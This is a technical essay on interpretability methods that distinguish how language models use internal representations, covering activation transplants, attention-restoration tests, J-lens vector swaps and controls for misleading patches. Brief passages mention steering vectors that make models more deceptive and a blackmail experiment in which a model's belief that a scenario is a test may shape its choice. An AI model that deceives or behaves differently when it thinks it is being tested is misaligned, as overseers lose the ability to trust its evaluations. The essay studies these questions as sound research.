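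Accuracy can't separate a relaying receiver from a recombining one, because both give the right answer. Ablation can't either, because both fail when researchers cut the channel. An ordinary patch, which copies in a message from another input, usually can't separate them either. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The patch comes from an input where Bill has the football and is still in the hospital. A relaying receiver then answers "hospital" because the message contains that word, and a recombining receiver gives the same answer because it looks up Bill. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

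He and Wu take the message from an input where Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. They change only this message and let the rest of the network run normally.

| What the receiver does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room, where Jeff is |
| Relays it | Kitchen, where Bill was in the other input |
| Recombines it with its own facts | Hospital, where Bill is in this input |

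They first calibrated the test on four small networks whose design determines where the answer is computed. In two, the receiver's output could depend only on the source's message, so the source had to compute the answer. In the other two, the source sent information about the person and the receiver read its own memory. All four answered every question correctly and depended on their channel. The transplant gave the relay answer in all 2,048 cases from the first pair and the recombination answer in all 2,048 from the second.

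He and Wu also trained two models with the same architecture on different data. In one model's data, they replaced the receiver's location facts with random ones, so that only the source could compute the answer. The two models answered 512 and 510 of 512 new questions correctly, and an ordinary patch changed both models' answers to the new one every time. The three-answer transplant showed that the first model always relayed and the second always recombined. In four further models, randomising the facts in a quarter of the two-step training examples was enough to produce mostly relay. A network may therefore relay even when the receiver could usually have done the look-up.

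The main result comes from AFGW, a 6.9-million-parameter language model whose modules communicate only through a shared workspace. Four versions answered 98% of new two-step questions. They gave the recombination answer in 97% of 2,048 cases after the transplant, and in 0.4% without it.

To keep this test clean, AFGW gives its modules separate memories and prevents its output from reading the workspace directly. In a similar model without those restrictions, replacing the workspace's broadcast changed none of 2,048 outputs, because one module did the whole computation. The 97% result shows that the test works and that a small network can learn to recombine, but it doesn't measure how often large language models do.

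### Changing only where the model looks

A recombination answer doesn't show how the message acted. He and Wu hypothesized that the message changes the receiver's query, the vector that selects a record from memory, so that the receiver retrieves Bill's record instead of Jeff's. They tested this by separating the message from the query.

| Test | Message | Query | Prediction if the message acts only through the query |
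|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | From the other input | Original | Room |
| Installation | Original | From the run with the transplant | Hospital |

Restoration brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installation reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047. Random changes to the query of the same size as the restoration left at least 93% of the transplant's effect in place. In the model trained to relay, restoration and installation never both succeeded.

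Both tests are necessary because the message and the query may only work together. Suppose the output is b × q, where the message b and the query q are both 0 originally and 1 after the transplant. Restoration gives 1 × 0 = 0, which by itself would suggest that the query produced the whole effect. But installation gives 0 × 1 = 0, so the new query isn't enough without the new message.

AFGW's messages have one part made of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and another part that isn't. Transplanting only the word-embedding part gave the recombination answer in 1,741 of 2,048 cases, while transplanting only the other part gave it in 41. A vector that represents a word can therefore also serve as a key for looking something up, so the fact that a J-lens vector promotes its own word is not evidence against it having a role in reasoning.

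### A name and a locker code

He and Wu then tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first answers a question about ownership with a name. It then reads a table of names and locker codes and has to give the code for the person it named. He and Wu replaced the layer-4 activation at the name with one from a run with a different owner. The model gave the different owner's code from the current table in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12 without the intervention.

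They adapted the query tests to attention patterns, which set how strongly each head weights each earlier position. One test restored the original patterns at the answer position in layers 20 to 27, and the other installed the patterns from the run with the transplant there. Both tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases where the transplant had changed the output. With random patterns that differed from the originals by a matched amount, both tests succeeded in only two cases.

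This is good evidence that a transformer can use a stored name to direct a later look-up. It is a weaker test of relay because the name comes before the table, so the transplanted activation couldn't have contained a code from the other table.

The Qwen experiment also shows that ablation can understate a representation's role, because a model can use a representation that it could also do without. When the researchers replaced what later positions read from the name with an average, the model still answered 69 of 128 questions correctly, down from 100. They found a clearer case in two versions of AFGW with a second route between modules. These models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the researchers switched off the workspace, but the transplant moved 76 and 134 outputs to the recombination answer.

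### An ant with eleven legs

He and Wu suggest workspace-like representations in large models as the next target for their tests. The following design for J-lens vectors is a proposal and has no results yet. It uses this prompt:

"In this story an ant has eleven legs and a spider has three. The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is"

The unaltered model should answer "three", which requires inferring that the animal is a spider and then finding the spider's leg count in the story. Researchers would keep only prompts where the model does this reliably and the lens shows "spider" during the question. They would then swap the "spider" and "ant" coordinates in the middle layers, on the question's tokens only, without intervening elsewhere in the run.

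| Answer after the swap | Account it fits |
|---|---|
| Three | The model ignored the swap |
| Ant | The vector only promoted its own word |
| Six | The vector brought up a stored association with real ants |
| Eleven | The model used the vector to look up the stated fact |

The swap must not be applied to the first sentence. If it were applied there too, the model might represent the spider as having eleven legs and the ant as having three. It would then look up "ant" and answer "three", the same answer it would give if the swap had no effect.

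An answer of "eleven" would be hard to attribute to the vector's own content. Researchers compute the "ant" vector from general text, where ants don't have eleven legs. They can also check in advance whether the swap favours "eleven" over "three" by computing

(v_eleven − v_three)·(v_ant − v_spider)

Exchanging the two numbers in the story, so that the ant has three legs and the spider eleven, makes the test stricter. The same swap should then move the answer from "eleven" to "three". A constant push towards one number can't explain both results. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* applied the same logic to edited puzzle states. With the edited state held fixed, the model favoured the next state that fitted the actual move over one that fitted a different move, by 57 percentage points in one puzzle and 68 in another.

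In the two-animal story, any disturbance that stops the model from answering "three" could make it answer "eleven", the only other number in the prompt. Researchers could add a third animal, such as a crab with nineteen legs. A general disturbance should then produce both "eleven" and "nineteen", while swapping in "ant" should favour "eleven" and swapping in "crab" should favour "nineteen". Researchers should also vary the order of the animals, in case the disturbed model picks whichever number came first.

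Researchers would also need to record the logits of all the candidate answers. "Ant" is an odd word after "the number of legs is", so the swap could raise its logit a lot and still leave "three" on top. If they looked only at the top answer, they would wrongly conclude that the swap had no effect. "Six" is also ambiguous, because the vector might carry the number itself or the model might look it up later in its stored knowledge.

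Even an answer of "eleven" would show only a further effect. To test mediation, researchers could ask about "the animal that builds anthills", which normally gets the answer "eleven", while holding the two animal coordinates at their values from the question about webs. The model should then answer "three" if it identifies the animal through those coordinates, and still answer "eleven" if it identifies the animal some other way.

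He and Wu's attention tests would also fit here. Restoring the original attention to the story after the swap should bring back "three", and installing the swapped run's attention in a normal run should produce "eleven". A failure would be harder to interpret, because many components may share the reading. In one of the steering study's two puzzles, blocking a single attention link removed 94% of the edit's effect, but in the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%.

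### Taking the answer out of the vector

Researchers can also remove a vector's push towards the words they are going to score. Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, works out the mathematics for vectors that make a model more or less deceptive, without running the experiment:

1. Choose words that would directly show the behaviour, such as "lie", "trick" and "honest".
2. Collect their unembedding rows, adjusted for the final rescaling, in a matrix A.
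3. Subtract the part of the steering vector v that lies in the span of those rows: v⊥ = v − A⁺Av, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A.
4. Steer with v⊥ and divide its effect on behaviour by the effect of v. Call this ratio ρ.

To first order, v⊥ can't change the chosen words' logits directly through the residual stream. So ρ should be near 0 if steering only promotes those words, and Gupta expects it to be between 0.5 and 1 if steering works mostly through later layers.

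The method can't cover the whole vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so in practice only the zero vector has no direct effect on any logit. A vector with no direct effect on the logits for "lie" and "trick" may still promote "deceitful". Gupta therefore recommends repeating the test with differently chosen word lists, and considers a result weak if it depends on one list.

For J-lens vectors, this subtraction removes too little. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the lens's Jacobian depends on every later layer, so the guaranteed effect includes whatever passes through those layers. Suppose the unembedding row is w = (1, 0) and the later layers add the second entry of the residual stream to the first. The J-lens vector is then (1, 1), and adding it raises the logit by 2. Gupta's subtraction leaves (0, 1), which has no direct effect on the logit but still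 raises it by 1 through the later layers. If that logit is the measured behaviour, ρ is 0.5 by definition, even though the vector only promotes its word.

A better option would be to subtract the J-lens vectors of the possible answers. In the legs riddle, let δ be the change that the swap makes to the activation, and let d = v₆ − v₈. Researchers would replace δ with

δ − (d·δ / ‖d‖²) d

This removes the average first-order push towards "6" over "8". In the earlier example, where the four entries stood for spider, ant, eight and six, the swap changed the activation by (−0.8, 0.8, −0.4, 0.4). Since d is (0, 0, −1, 1), the subtraction leaves (−0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). The swap still replaces spider with ant, but it no longer adds any "six" or removes any "eight".

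If the answer still changes to 6, the later layers probably computed it from "ant". If the effect disappears, the swap was mostly promoting the answer directly. The subtraction can't rule out the "Frenchness" account, in which a general association combines with the question to give the answer. It can also miss a direct push toward the answer that occurs only in this prompt, though researchers could reduce that problem by computing d from the prompt's own Jacobian.

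### Matching the size and the direction

The function vectors that worked at 26 and 77 times the natural change hardly worked at natural size, so experiments should vary the strength. For a J-lens swap, researchers could record the "spider" and "ant" coordinates on many ordinary prompts about each animal. They would first set the coordinates to typical values for the other animal, then increase the change in steps and report the effect at each strength.

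If the model normally uses these coordinates, changing them by an amount seen on ordinary inputs should have some effect. An effect that appears only at ten times that amount would be weak evidence that the model normally uses them. But a change at one layer and position may have no effect because the model has copies elsewhere, so the test should change the coordinates at all the positions and layers where the lens shows the concept.

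*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors that change which tool a model calls with three useful controls of the same size: the unembedding row for the first token of the target tool's name, the difference between that row and the original tool's row, and a random direction. If steering worked only by pointing at the tool's name, the target's row should work equally well. This explanation is plausible because Billa found that steering tends to succeed where the vector already points at the target word.

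For the legs riddle, the comparisons could be:

| Direction added instead, at the same size | What equal success in producing "6" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random | Almost any disturbance changes the answer this way |
| Vector for an unrelated word | The effect isn't specific to ants |
| v₆ − v₈ | The swap may only promote the answer |
| Average on ant prompts minus average on spider prompts | The J-lens vectors aren't privileged |

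The middle layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times more than random directions, so matching directions by length isn't always fair. Researchers should also match them by how much they disturb the output on unrelated prompts. Even if a J-lens vector then beats all four comparisons, another direction for the same concept may work better, as R-lens vectors did in most of the models tested.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

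A patch can succeed through a pathway that the model wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for spiders and 0 for ants, but later layers don't use it. They use only the second, which is 0 for both animals. Researchers copy the part of the spider activation that lies along (1, 1) into the ant run. The spider activation is (1, 0), so this part is (0.5, 0.5). The ant activation changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because the second entry is no longer 0. Copying the whole spider activation would have left the second entry at 0 and the output unchanged.

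Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. A patch that fits the definition therefore isn't necessarily misleading, but experiments should still check for a dormant pathway like the one in the toy example.

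One check is to copy the whole activation at the same positions and layers. If copying the direction alone changes the answer but copying the whole activation doesn't, a dormant pathway becomes a serious explanation. If copying the whole activation also changes the answer, researchers still can't attribute that effect to the direction, because the copy includes everything else in the activation.

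J-lens vectors can have this problem too. In the earlier example, the network computes h₁ + 5h₂, and h₂ is always 0 on real text. Adding 0.1 times the J-lens vector (1, 5) raises the output by 2.6, and 2.5 of that comes from changing h₂. Researchers could split the swap into the part along which spider and ant prompts differ and the part along which they don't, then test each separately. If only the second part changes the answer, the effect is little evidence of how the unaltered model works.

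### Activations that no prompt produces

A related problem can arise even when each value looks normal on its own. Suppose two entries are always both 0 or both 1. Changing one of them can give (1, 0), a combination the later layers have never received. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., ICLR 2026) found that common interventions often move activations away from those the model produces naturally. Some of these shifts are harmless because they lie along directions that don't affect behaviour, but others trigger hidden pathways and change the output in misleading ways.

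A coordinate swap is likely to create unnatural combinations. In ordinary text, an animal that spins webs is hardly ever an ant, so combining "ant" with "spins webs" is unnatural at any strength. This is partly unavoidable, because isolating a variable means changing it without changing the things that normally go with it.

Researchers could use stories to test whether an unnatural combination of coordinates explains the swap's effect. They could write prompts that say "In this story ants spin webs", record the activations when the model reads a question about the web-spinning animal, and compare them with the swapped activations. They could also copy the two coordinates from those runs instead of exchanging them by formula. If the model gives the same answer with both methods, the unnatural combination is less likely to explain the result.

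A simpler check is to measure how far an edited activation is from its nearest neighbours among real ones, and compare that with the usual distance between real activations. A large distance would be a warning that the edited activation is unlike real ones. A small distance wouldn't rule out that the edit activates a hidden pathway, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a change can be small overall and still be large along the one direction that activates the pathway.

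### Keeping the text the same

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* treats causal results that involve sampling as less reliable, because an ablation might affect a model's behavior only through the text it writes, as in the blackmail experiment.

Researchers could separate the effect of the written words from any other effect of the ablation by writing the model's reasoning for it and measuring only the final choice. They would prepare two versions of the reasoning, one with a statement that the scenario is a test and one without it, and run each with and without the ablation. If only the written words matter, the choice should depend on the version but not on the ablation. If an unwritten representation matters, the ablation should change the choice even when the text is identical.

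This design can't show that the representation is specifically about tests, because any ablation might make the model behave worse. As a control, researchers would need to remove equally active vectors for unrelated words. The prepared text may also differ from what the model would have written, so researchers should take it from the model's own earlier runs where possible.

Another option is a task where the guaranteed effect and the proposed role push the output in opposite directions. The experiment on avoiding an implied word used such a task. Removing the "France" vector early made the model say "France" more often when it was supposed to avoid the word. The experiment was modelled on a method from psychology that sets deliberate control against an automatic response.

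Dehaene and colleagues suggest another psychological test with a similar structure, the local-global test. In a sequence made of groups like AAAAB, the letter after an A is usually another A, but the pattern of the whole group requires a B after four As. If the J-space carries the larger pattern, ablating it should make the model continue with A instead of B. If the ablation only damages the model, its errors should be less systematic. But a model might produce the B by copying from an earlier group, so this test would need varied sequences that simple copying can't complete.

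### Fixing the predictions first

Researchers running J-lens experiments have many choices to make, including the layers, token positions, strength and number of vectors. If each of 20 independent settings had a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared to work. He and Wu reduced this risk by fixing their main test cases, the point of intervention and the scoring before evaluating the models. They chose cases using only the facts in each input, and counted every case, including those the model normally got wrong.

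Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the quantity to estimate, the interventions that count, and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. For the story about legs, the quantity could be the average change in the log-probability of "eleven" minus that of "three". The interventions would be natural-sized swaps on the question's tokens, in layers chosen using a separate set of stories. The basic swap can't distinguish, for example, the explanation that the model normally identifies the animal through these vectors from the explanation that it merely responds to them when someone changes them.

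Researchers should also decide in advance what would count against a causal role. For example, the swap might hardly change any of the logits on prompts where the lens clearly shows "spider" and where copying the whole activation from a question about ants does change the answer. The second condition shows that the animal's identity can still affect the answer at the place where the researchers intervened.
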